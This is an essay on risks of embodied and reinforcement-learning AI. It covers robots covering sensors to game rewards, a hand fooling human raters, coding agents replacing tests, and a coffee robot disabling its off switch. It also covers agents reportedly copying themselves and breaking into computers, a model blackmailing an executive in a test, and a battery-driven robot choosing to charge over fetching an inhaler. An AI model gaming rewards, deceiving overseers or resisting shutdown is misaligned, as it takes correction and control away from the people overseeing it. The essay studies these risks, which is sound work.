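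Speed is a separate problem for language models. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested produced one every two and a half to five seconds. They paused the simulation while each model worked out its next command, which isn't possible with a real robot. Usually, the language model instead writes a control program or directs a trained controller, either of which runs much faster than the model. An arm bolted to a table is easier to control because it won't fall over while waiting for a command. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, adds slow internet connections to the causes of delay but says these limits can probably be overcome.

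Batteries limit how long mobile robots can work. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours, and so do long-endurance flying and underwater drones. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough ground. A machine with a two-hour battery can work a 20-hour day only if someone or something keeps recharging it.

### The dispute over dexterity

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, thinks robots with humanlike dexterity are a long way off. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that skilled handwork depends on touch. A human hand has thousands of touch sensors, and people whose fingertips are numb become clumsy at jobs like lighting a match. A robot that learns from video gets no touch information, however much it watches. Brooks adds that speech and image recognition relied on decades of work on capturing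 sound and pictures, and that there is no equivalent for touch.

Brooks is equally sceptical about using language models to control robots. He told Samuel Greengard, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* reproduces Greengard's article.

The opposing view is that the main limit is control software. If a person can steer a robot through a task to create training data, the robot's body is capable of the task, and what's missing is software that can do what the person did. The roboticist Scientific American interviewed had designed household challenges that he expected to require a sense of force, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras and simple grippers, and he now says that he "wildly underestimated what's possible".

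Recent progress also favours this view. XDOF's scores doubled in two months, presumably without any change to the arms. Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised the success rate for closing a toolbox lid from 0% to 93%, and for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October simulation in which a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, with no change to the robot's hardware.

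But demonstrations are a biased sample, because people record the tasks they can do by remote control, which leaves out anything they could do only by feel. The key-turning robot was about five times slower than a person, and Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded at the challenges only about 52% of the time. Better hands are becoming available, although more joints don't give a robot a sense of touch. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) describes a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move).

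Brooks's remark about language now looks mistaken, since language models hold the top two places in Playground's ranking of robot controllers. His argument about touch looks stronger, because few of the tasks that robots have mastered depend on touch. If he is right about that, it matters more for premise 4 than for premise 2, because carrying a package or opening a valve takes little dexterity, while maintaining power stations and computer hardware probably takes a lot.

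### Whether safeguards trained for chat carry over

AI companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, mostly using examples in text. Butter-Bench, published in 2025 by Sharrock and colleagues at the company Andon Labs, included an early test of whether this training still works in a robot. The researchers connected language models to a robot vacuum cleaner and had them help deliver butter in an office. The models moved the robot by choosing simple commands such as drive, turn and take a photo. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95% on the same tasks. These models were from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's models would do.

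The more lasting finding is that Claude, while steering the robot, photographed confidential material and gave the picture to the user. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* contrasts this with the model's refusal to reveal a user's secrets in text, and concludes that its training had instilled only a "shallow restriction". But the model may not have recognised that a blurry photo of a screen showed anything confidential, in which case the result doesn't show whether it would have withheld material it recognised as confidential.

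Even a model that refused every harmful request could do harm with a robot, because many dangerous actions start with harmless instructions. For example, a robot told to "bring me my tea quickly" could hurt a toddler sitting in its way. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that text-based safeguards don't check whether a movement is safe in the robot's surroundings. They recommend also checking proposed actions against physical constraints and adding hardware that can block unsafe commands.

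It also matters which model has the safeguards. Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.5% in Google DeepMind's November 2026 test of resistance to deliberate manipulation. But 凤凰网科技 notes that this score does not apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the robot arms.

When one model plans a robot's task and another controls its movements, the second model gets instructions such as "pick up the bottle" and may have no information about what the bottle is for. Training it to refuse harmful tasks would do little good if none of its instructions looked harmful. The planner is better placed to refuse because it has information about the whole task, but safety then depends on the planner being aligned.

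A planner could catch some of the VLA's mistakes. Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a VLA and found that newer ones were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail. But the VLA still did worse overall with a supervisor than alone, so a company that cared only about finished tasks would have a reason to leave the supervisor out.

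## Learning from its own experience instead of from people

Robots that learn by imitating people can do roughly what those people did. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score, called reward. The system can discover methods that nobody had thought of, including some that people would have ruled out. This mainly affects premise 1, that a system's aims conflict with ours.

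### The era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, is the best-known case for having AI learn mainly from its own experience. Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and Silver led work on it at Google DeepMind, including AlphaZero, which taught itself to play Go and chess. They argue that imitation alone probably can't take AI far past human ability, because human data can't contain discoveries that people haven't made. Their example of an alternative is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs.

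Silver and Sutton expect AI that learns from experience to differ from chatbots in four ways:

- It learns from one long stream of experience. Little carries over from one chatbot conversation to the next, but a health assistant could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and keep adapting.
- It acts and observes in the world, and not just through conversation. It might run programs, point a telescope or control a robot arm in a laboratory.
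- Its rewards come from measured consequences. An expert who rates a cake recipe on paper is guessing, while someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it was good.
- Its reasoning need not resemble human thought. It might calculate in something other than human language, and plan with a world model, which predicts what each action would lead to.

As the cake example shows, people can still provide reward. Silver and Sutton object to people judging an action in advance, because the system then can't discover better actions that its judges wouldn't recognise.

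Investors have taken the idea seriously. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion.

### The reward formula and a dust sensor

A reinforcement-learning system has a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest value of

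J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here π is the policy and J(π) is its overall score. R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. E is the expected value, the average over everything that might happen if the system followed π. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If each step lasts a minute and γ is 0.99, a reward received an hour from now counts for about 55% as much as the same reward received now.

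The rewards have to reflect everything the developers want from the system. Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for every minute its dust sensor detects no dust, and nothing otherwise. The house starts dirty and takes 20 minutes to clean. If it then stays clean, the robot's discounted total is about 82.

The robot could also cover the sensor with a towel. If covering it took 20 minutes, the robot would still score 82, because the reward is the same whether the floor is clean or the sensor is blocked. If it took one minute, the robot would score 99. The towel would also keep blocking the sensor, while the floor would need cleaning again. If the robot had to clean for the first 20 minutes of every hour, it would score only about 60.

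Researchers have long worried about such robots. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described an office robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. They noted that capping the reward wouldn't help, because the robot earns no more with its eyes closed than it would for a clean office. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) suggests that a robot vacuum rewarded for the dust it collects might puncture its bag and collect the same dust forever.

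*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an exact condition for when this can happen and illustrates it with a robot that cleans three rooms. A stand-in reward is hackable if it ranks any two sets of clean rooms in the opposite order from the true reward. Suppose a family values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the robot gets one point per room. It scores more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning only the kitchen, which the family would prefer. If the kitchen were worth 2, the same reward would not be hackable, because any two rooms would be worth more to the family than any one. So a reward can leave things out without being hackable, but it's hard to know in advance which omissions are harmless.

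Training may not find the policy that scores best under the formula. A robot that has never covered its sensor has never been rewarded for doing so, and might just learn to clean. But a real robot could drive under a bedspread by accident, and if its sensor then stopped detecting dust, training would reinforce driving there. A robot with a capable language model could also plan to cover its sensor without having tried it.

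### The safety argument

The argument that learning from experience makes AI harder to control has four steps:

1. Data from people carries human concepts and habits as well as facts.
2. A system shaped mainly by reward need not keep those habits.
3. What it learns can go beyond what people can check.
4. If it keeps learning after its release, it is no longer the system that its developers tested.

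A language model picks up human habits because it learns by predicting what people wrote. If someone asks it how to make a house quieter, it suggests rugs and thicker curtains, and doesn't suggest getting rid of the children. Nobody had to write a rule against that, because the model reproduces what people would probably say, and the people whose writing it learned from took for granted that the children would stay.

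A system that learns from reward can observe people without picking up their habits. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that people who queue get ice cream. Most human observers also feel some urge to follow the norm of queuing, but Byrnes thinks this comes from social instincts that a reward-trained system wouldn't have. If pushing in got the ice cream sooner and brought no penalty, the system would be rewarded more for pushing in.

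How much a system loses of what it learned from people depends on its training. Language models first learn from a huge amount of human text, and developers often penalise them during reward training for drifting too far from what they learned. Byrnes notes that without this penalty, strong training on a reward can produce nonsense, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over. The second step is therefore much more convincing for the systems Silver and Sutton want to build than for a language model with some added reward training.

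Knowledge that goes beyond ours is sometimes easy to check. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play, and anyone could see that they won. A computer can check a proof that no person can follow. Problems arise when the result is easy to check but the side effects aren't. Suppose a cleaning robot found a mixture of household products that removed every stain. Its owner could see that the carpet was clean, but might not learn for years that the fumes were harmful. Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

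### Robots that keep learning after their tests

Most AI models stop learning when their developers release them, so a safety test of the released model stays relevant. If a robot completes 3,000 trials without injuring anyone, and the trials are a fair sample of its work, its developers can be about 95% confident that it would injure someone in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. But if the robot learns every night, that estimate applies only to the version they tested. If the trials take ten days, the developers can't finish testing one version before the next replaces it.

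A company can avoid this by collecting experience from its robots, retraining the model centrally and testing each version before release. That would slow learning, so the company would face some pressure to test less or update more often. It could instead test the learning process, to find out whether robots that start out safe stay safe after months of varied experience. This would be a better test of a robot that never stops learning, but it would take months.

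Robots still have trouble with continual learning because new lessons can overwrite old ones. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) trained a model on ten handling tasks with real robots, one task after another, some using one arm and some using two. Training only on each new task made the model forget much of what it had learned before. Mixing earlier data into the new training, a method called experience replay, largely prevented this. With the same amount of computing, it also worked better than training on all the tasks together.

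The experiment measured skills, but a robot might forget safe habits in the same way. If its developers replayed thousands of successful grasps but no examples of stopping when a child came near, its grasping might improve while it became less likely to stop for children. Tests of its grasping wouldn't reveal this decline.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results for models that had already learned from broad collections of images, text and robot demonstrations. If the result holds up, safe habits may last longer than the ten-task experiment suggests. The original safety test could still go out of date, because a robot can keep everything it knew and also learn something dangerous.

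Sutton thinks AI should never stop learning. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls severe forgetting "totally curable" and objects to the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. If Oak Lab succeeds, one round of testing before release will be much less useful for predicting how a system behaves a year later.

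### Silver and Sutton's safeguards

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own will give people fewer chances to step in. They also think learning from experience has some safety advantages.

One advantage of learning from experience is that the system can adapt. A fixed system may become unsuitable when the world changes, while one that learns could adjust to a pandemic or work around a broken part. It could also notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it, provided its reward penalises upsetting them. But a robot might also learn to get around a speed limiter that keeps it from finishing its work, because the limiter affects its reward in the same way as a faulty motor.

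Silver and Sutton's main proposal, which they call bi-level optimisation, is to let users adjust the reward. If someone asked an assistant to improve their fitness, a neural network would turn that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The assistant would learn to increase this reward, while the user's reports of how satisfied they were would gradually change how the network combined the measurements. At one level the assistant optimises the measurements, and at the other the network optimises the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a large amount of independent learning.

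This could help with the cleaning robot. When its owner complained about the dirty floor, the network would give less weight to the dust sensor and more to the dust in the bag. If the robot then began to empty its bag and vacuum up the same dust again, the owner could complain again. The owner ends up with a cleaner house as long as someone notices each trick before it does much damage. Silver and Sutton say that misaligned rewards can "often" be corrected this way, but that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed.

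But the system can also learn to fool the person who gives the feedback. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists a case in which a person judged a robot hand's attempts to grasp a ball through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it was holding the ball. Training reinforced the hovering because it got good ratings, and nothing suggests that the system had any concept of deceiving someone.

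The last safeguard is the time it takes to learn from physical experience. A system has to wait to see the results of its actions, and even a drug designed by AI needs lengthy trials. Silver and Sutton suggest that this delay may naturally limit how quickly AI improves itself.

How much the need for real-world experience slows learning depends on what the system is learning. A skill that takes 10,000 hours of practice would take one robot about 14 months, but 1,000 robots that share what they learn could master it in ten hours. Simulated practice can be faster still. More robots can't speed up a process that takes a fixed amount of time, such as a six-month drug trial. The need for real-world experience therefore probably slows learning a lot in medicine and some materials science, but only a little for skills like opening doors.

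Physical mistakes also do more damage than digital ones. At a 2025 event that Harris (2025) describes in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said reinforcement learning could in principle steer the Large Hadron Collider's magnets, but a single error could send protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Silver replied that the method belongs where mistakes are small and a system can learn from them to avoid big ones. This is sensible advice about accidents, but it helps less with a robot that covers its sensor, because the robot's reward doesn't penalize that.

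### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning this kind of AI, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will probably learn by reinforcement, but he does not think their proposals would make such systems safe. He expects systems built this way to resemble human sociopaths, cooperating only while it benefits them.

Byrnes first considers the fitness assistant. If its reward depends on steps, a sufficiently capable assistant could get more reward by forcing the user to exercise without end, or by taking their step counter and attaching it to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on the user's feedback, it could pressure the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes argues that having many such signals to choose from, even 100, doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something terrible.

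Developers already deal with failures like these by switching off a system that misbehaves, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working for quite a while, and to keep producing impressive and profitable AI. The approach stops working once a system can plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle. At that point, a system with the wrong aims would do best by behaving well until nobody could switch it off.

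Even a perfect reward might not prevent loss of control. The reward arrives only after the system has acted, so a system that plans ahead usually rates its plans with a learned estimate of the reward, called a value function. This estimate can be badly wrong about a plan unlike anything the system has tried. Byrnes gives the example of a person who has never tried an addictive drug and refuses it because the idea of becoming addicted puts them off, even though the drug would be very rewarding for their brain. Refusing is good for the person, but it shows that a learner can end up pursuing something other than its reward. If an AI system's mistaken plan were to copy itself to a server outside its developers' control, correcting its value function afterwards would be too late.

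Byrnes considers several possible solutions. Rewarding only short-term results would give a system less reason to gather power, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Developers could try to copy whatever makes kindness rewarding to most people, but nobody yet knows how that part of the brain works. He still thinks a solution probably exists, partly because some people are both very capable and kind.

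### The answers to Byrnes

In an earlier interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being could be asked to make paperclips and would change course as soon as they began to distress people. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that signs of distress are just another measurement, which a system could reduce by stopping people from showing distress.

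A commenter on Byrnes's essay is more hopeful, arguing that reward hacking also makes AI less useful, so developers may have to solve it before they can build anything dangerously capable. AlphaZero became superhuman at games in which there was practically no way to cheat, whereas a system that learned to write convincing but worthless research papers would never become that capable.

Byrnes thinks developers can get around this without solving alignment. They could tell an AI to earn a billion dollars, then press a reward button only once the money was in the bank. The AI would get no reward for faking results, so it would have to become competent, and the arrangement would work until the AI could seize the button. The commenter objects that waiting for people to confirm results is slow and expensive, and that securing the button would require real progress on safety.

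Byrnes seems to have the better argument for work with a clear result, because companies already wait to find out whether a product sells. Both sides agree that the button would work less well for tasks where people can't tell good work from bad. Byrnes thinks alignment research is one of those tasks, since experts have disagreed about it for years. If he is right, this kind of training will improve AI's ability to make money sooner than its ability to make itself safe.

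Another commenter asks whether reward training would produce a schemer, since it might instead produce a loose set of habits that don't add up to a plan, as many human values seem to be. Byrnes answers that a system could be just as callous out of habit as by calculation. That is true, but his argument about switching the system off depends on the system making plans. A robot that covers its sensor out of habit would probably keep covering it while its developers moved to switch the robot off.

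Sutton's public remarks mostly address the fear of AI rather than Byrnes's technical argument. In the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he says that people and organisations who benefit from the fear are stoking it. Even if he is right, that doesn't affect whether a robot would cover its sensor. Sutton also questions the goal of permanent control. At a 2023 discussion that Rifat summarises in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that giving advanced AI autonomy may one day be desirable and even necessary. People who share that view may find Byrnes's conclusion less alarming, but the view isn't evidence against that conclusion.

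Byrnes's argument is about systems whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning, and most robots in 2026 aren't like that. He says the apparent kindness of a language model is some evidence of real good behaviour, because the model takes its tendencies from people. He also says bad behaviour has been increasing as developers add more reward training. If he's right, the danger will grow gradually as more of a system's behaviour comes from reward.

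### Whether the body or the training matters

An AI doesn't need a body to learn from its own experience. AlphaProof learned almost entirely this way, and all of its experience was digital. Many robots, by contrast, have learned mostly from people.

| | Learned mostly from people | Learned mostly from its own experience |
|---|---|---|
| No body | A chatbot | AlphaProof |
| Body | A robot arm that imitates demonstrations | A robot hand that handles a Rubik's cube |

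Even the robot hand belongs to what Silver and Sutton call the era of simulation, when systems practised in simulators with clear rewards. A developer who wanted to keep human habits in a system would therefore have to look at how it was trained, because they would learn very little from whether it had a body.

A body can give an AI more ways to tamper with its reward. Amodei and colleagues point out that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, always has to compute the reward. A robot may be able to reach that hardware, and it can also fool a sensor by rearranging what is in front of it. But an AI without a body can cheat too. Byrnes mentions coding systems that could earn full marks by replacing the tests of their code with tests that always pass. AlphaProof was safer in this respect because a proof checker is hard to fool, and few household chores can be checked as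 reliably.

In other ways, a body makes learning from experience less worrying. A robot's practice wears out parts and breaks things, and people can often watch it, whereas software can go through millions of attempts before anyone looks at one. If reward training produces dangerous aims, they may well appear first in a system without a body and reach robots when that system starts to control them.

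Human data may also be less reassuring than it seems, because people lie, hold grudges and seize power, and they have written about it at length. A model that learns from them can learn how to do these things and when people tend to do them. Byrnes himself compares a possible AI takeover to the European conquest of the Americas, in which settlers broke treaties with people who had helped them. Most of those settlers presumably had ordinary social instincts, which didn't protect the people they treated as outsiders.

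Human data gives a system both good and bad habits to draw on, and further training can favour the good ones. Training on reward alone provides neither, but the system can rediscover bad habits that increase its reward, as the robot hand did with the ball. It could also rediscover cooperation, for as long as cooperation was rewarded. The advantage of human data is that it contains examples of people behaving well when they gain nothing from it, though nobody can be sure which examples a model will follow in an unfamiliar situation.

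### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Some researchers think that AI will need a body, or at least direct experience of the world, to become as generally intelligent as people. If so, embodiment would add more than physical abilities, because dangerous levels of capability might depend on it.

People who argue for learning from experience usually cite infants. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that Sutton showed an audience a video of a baby crawling around and examining toys to illustrate how people make new knowledge through experience, which he argued language models still couldn't do. He and Javed also defend the "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. If they are right, an agent's picture of the world is always an approximation and has to keep changing as the agent meets new situations. The history of science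 supports part of this. Silver and Sutton point out that a system trained only on the thinking of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and that people got further by running experiments.

However, these are arguments for contact with the world, which a system can have without a body of its own. GPT-5's search for cheaper protein recipes in a robotic laboratory looks very much like creating new knowledge through experience. Most of Silver and Sutton's examples are assistants, tutors and scientific agents that need only measurements and a way to act. Mathematics requires even less, and systems without bodies have become extremely good at it.

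Robots provide further evidence against the hypothesis. If physical experience were the main route to general intelligence, driverless taxis ought to be well ahead, but they can do little except drive, even though they have driven much further than any person. General language models also now control robots better than most models built for the purpose, so knowledge from text, images and code seems to transfer to physical tasks much better than the hypothesis predicts.

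A narrower version is more plausible. Some abilities probably depend on physical experience, especially those that rely on touch, as Rodney Brooks argues. A person can read a lot about kneading dough and still not know when to stop. An AI system might reach superhuman ability in mathematics and persuasion but remain clumsy at handling objects. It would then have to learn physical skills through robots, only as fast as physical practice allowed, or keep relying on people for them.

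## Whether self-maintenance gives a machine goals of its own

If a robot's reward measured the charge in its own battery, training would push it to seek electricity whether or not anyone had work for it. Some researchers think bodily needs like this would give a machine goals of its own, as hunger does for an animal. They disagree about whether those goals would make the machine more dangerous or kinder. Others think such needs hardly matter, because a capable machine with almost any goal would have a reason to keep itself running, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

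### Three reasons to recharge

Three delivery robots could all drive to a socket when their batteries run low. They would look the same while charging, but differ in why they recharge and what would make them stop.

| Kind of self-maintenance | Why the robot recharges | What would make it stop |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | A rule in its program tells it to | Someone deletes the rule |
| Instrumental | It can't deliver parcels with a flat battery | Someone cancels the deliveries |
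| Intrinsic | Its reward measures how full its battery is | Someone retrains it with a different reward |

Only a robot with intrinsic self-maintenance has anything like a goal of its own. But instrumental self-maintenance may be enough for loss of control, because a robot that keeps people away from its off switch so that it can deliver parcels is just as hard to stop as one that does so to preserve itself for its own sake.

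### The coffee robot

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* quotes an early version of instrumental convergence from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that AI systems will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless people explicitly build them otherwise. In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, about a robot that fetches coffee: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot that can plan would have this reason to preserve itself even if it didn't fear death or feel anything at all.

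Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off on its way to the kitchen. If it does nothing about this, it delivers the coffee 90% of the time. If it can disable its switch without hindering the delivery, doing so raises that to 100%. A robot that always chose the action most likely to get the coffee delivered would therefore disable the switch. Similar reasoning would lead it to collect spare batteries, improve its own planning and keep people from giving it a different goal.

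The robot's motive to protect itself can also be weak. If disabling the switch carried a 15% chance of breaking its arm, the robot would deliver the coffee only 85% of the time, so it would do better to leave the switch alone. Once the coffee is on the desk, it has no reason to protect itself. A robot whose goal was to keep the office supplied with coffee for ten years would have a reason to protect itself for much longer, and more time to find a low-risk way to do so.

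Boudry thinks the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". A chess program has the goal of winning, but none has ever stopped anyone from unplugging it when it was about to win. He says developers should give AI systems goals that apply only while they are running, and perhaps add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces their reward to zero.

The chess program is weak evidence, because it can only make chess moves. It has no information about its plug and couldn't act on that information if it had it. A robot with a camera, a map of the building and a capable language model could get that information and act on it.

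Goals that apply only while the robot is running are more promising. If the robot's score ignored every trip on which someone switched it off, disabling the switch wouldn't improve its score. But a robot that had just spilled the coffee would score higher if someone switched it off, because the trip would no longer count. Another weakness of the zero-reward rule is that it punishes only resistance that somebody detects.

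Boudry and Omohundro disagree less than they seem to. Omohundro makes an exception for systems that people explicitly build not to have goals of their own, and Boudry expects people to build them that way because it would be foolish not to. But developers don't yet know how to do that reliably.

Boudry also says that language models respond only when prompted and are indifferent to interruption. This describes chatbots better than the agents of 2026, which can work for days on one task. Several readers make this objection in comments on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, and one argues that OpenAI's agents were preserving themselves when they broke into Hugging Face, because they set up a swarm of short-lived computing environments to avoid detection. If so, the self-preservation was probably instrumental, since METR, which investigated the attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn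 how their evaluation was scored.

### Hossaini's argument from biology

*Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) starts from biology instead of planning. A virus and a bacterium both carry genetic information, but a virus outside a cell does nothing, while a bacterium captures energy and uses it to maintain itself and multiply. Hossaini thinks organisms act for themselves because they use energy in this way. Everything physical runs down, and an organism lasts only if it keeps capturing energy and rebuilding its parts. Self-maintenance is therefore its first task, and both hostility and docility come from it. Software agents, by contrast, work towards goals that somebody else gave them.

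This kind of agency evolved long before intelligence. Slime moulds, which have no brain, can solve a hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. Hossaini notes that bacteria kill more people than smart bombs do, and that smallpox and invasive mussels have also caused widespread harm. He therefore expects that machines able to seek energy and reproduce could cause such harm while they were still very stupid.

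The arithmetic of reproduction supports him. Suppose ten machines get loose, and each builds an average of 1.1 working copies of itself before it breaks down. After 100 generations there would be about 138,000 of them. If each built only 0.9 copies, they would almost certainly die out. Intelligence matters here only if it changes that average, and a stupid machine might average more than one copy in a place with plenty of sunlight and spare parts. All this assumes that a machine could build a copy of itself, which is a separate question.

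Hossaini's claim that such machines would have interests of their own is harder to accept. A bushfire also captures energy and spreads, but it doesn't have goals. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, accepts the comparison and treats fire as the most elementary form of life. But if a fire counts as alive, being alive isn't enough for the kind of goal that premise 1 is about. A fire stops when it meets a wide enough road, whereas a system with such a goal tries something else when people block its first attempt.

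Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would ban autonomous systems from harvesting energy directly from their surroundings. He also wants containment plans borrowed from epidemiology, and energy audits of digital systems to look for signs that self-sustaining agents have already emerged on the internet.

An inspector could check whether a robot obeyed the ban, which is an advantage because it is much easier to find out whether a machine has a solar panel than whether it is aligned. Read literally, though, the ban would cover a solar-powered weather buoy that steers itself, which can't reproduce and is harmless. It might not cover a robot that unplugged a freezer to use the socket, and it wouldn't cover a software agent that paid for its own computing. Most of the danger Hossaini describes comes from reproduction, so a ban on machines that both gather their own energy and build copies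 of themselves would fit his argument better.

### Whether machines are more like dogs or wolves

Boudry and Friederich think self-preservation comes from natural selection, so a machine that people design needn't have it. They are answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that AI development already meets the conditions for natural selection, because AI systems differ from one another, some of the differences make them more successful, and later systems inherit those differences. He expects the result to be selfish AI.

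Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, so selection made dogs more obedient. AI companies likewise decide which systems to release and which to build on. Boudry and Friederich concede that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems might well resist anyone who tried to switch them off if the systems went feral, reproducing and competing without human control for enough generations.

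But the people who select robots may want self-maintenance. A warehouse would rather have a robot whose battery never runs out, so it would tend to buy the model that was best at finding power. Even if people controlled every purchase, each generation would be better than the last at keeping itself running.

Language models can also pick up self-preservation from human writing, which reflects the strong wish to stay alive that evolution gave people. Boudry describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude, acting as the email agent of a fictional company, blackmailed an executive who was about to replace it. He attributes this to role play, because every detail of the scenario pointed towards blackmail and the model continued the story. That may well be right, but role-played blackmail would still harm a real executive, and a robot playing the same part could also cause physical harm. Boudry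 accepts that this sort of imitation is a reason not to give today's agents free access to people's email and bank accounts.

The dispute continued in 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on AI that could evolve. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens without that control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates these with domestication and going feral, so the two sides agree about the categories but disagree about how close AI is to going feral.

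Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, give three reasons to worry:

- People can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.
- A system that deceives people gains leverage over them, and could use it to start reproducing.
- AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and have broken into other computers to do it.

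Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He thinks deception requires a deceiver that stands to gain from it. If a moth's wings fool birds, its genes are more likely to spread, but a language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

The comparison with breeders is only partly reassuring, because a dog can't work out what its breeder is looking for. Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI with selfish aims might work out what people are selecting for and hide those aims, but they object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. That is a fair objection to Hendrycks's argument, but it gives no reassurance if the aims came from somewhere else, such as a badly chosen reward. Boudry's point about the moth also gives no reassurance, because it concerns what counts as deception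 and not what a system will do.

The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the fact that AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels calls the speed this would allow "deeply alarming". Boudry and Friederich say that evolution by design wouldn't be blind, so it needn't favour selfishness. Both could be right, because a system that redesigned itself would move faster towards whatever it was already aiming at.

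Müller and his co-authors favor policies similar to Boudry's. They want people to keep complete control over the reproduction of AI systems, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) points out that regulators would first need a measurable way to tell when a system had become able to evolve.

### A robot with a battery set point

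Developers could also build bodily needs into a robot on purpose. The usual method is homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed to explain how animals learn to meet their needs. An animal has set points, or ideal values, for things like temperature and blood sugar. Its drive is its distance from them:

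D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of need number i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

For a robot whose only need is a full battery, the drive is d² when n is 4 and m is 2, where d is how far the battery is below 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. At 90% charge, adding ten points reduces the drive from 1 to 0, for a reward of 1. At 30%, adding ten points reduces it from 49 to 36, for a reward of 13. Charging is worth more to the robot when its battery is low, as food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry.

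Suppose the robot's owner asks it to bring an inhaler from upstairs. The trip uses ten points of charge, and the robot could gain ten by charging for the same length of time. Its developers have added a bonus of 10 for obeying.

| Battery | Reward for charging | Reward for obeying, with the bonus | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 7 | Obeys |
| 80% | 3 | 5 | Obeys |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | Charges |
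| 30% | 13 | −5 | Charges |

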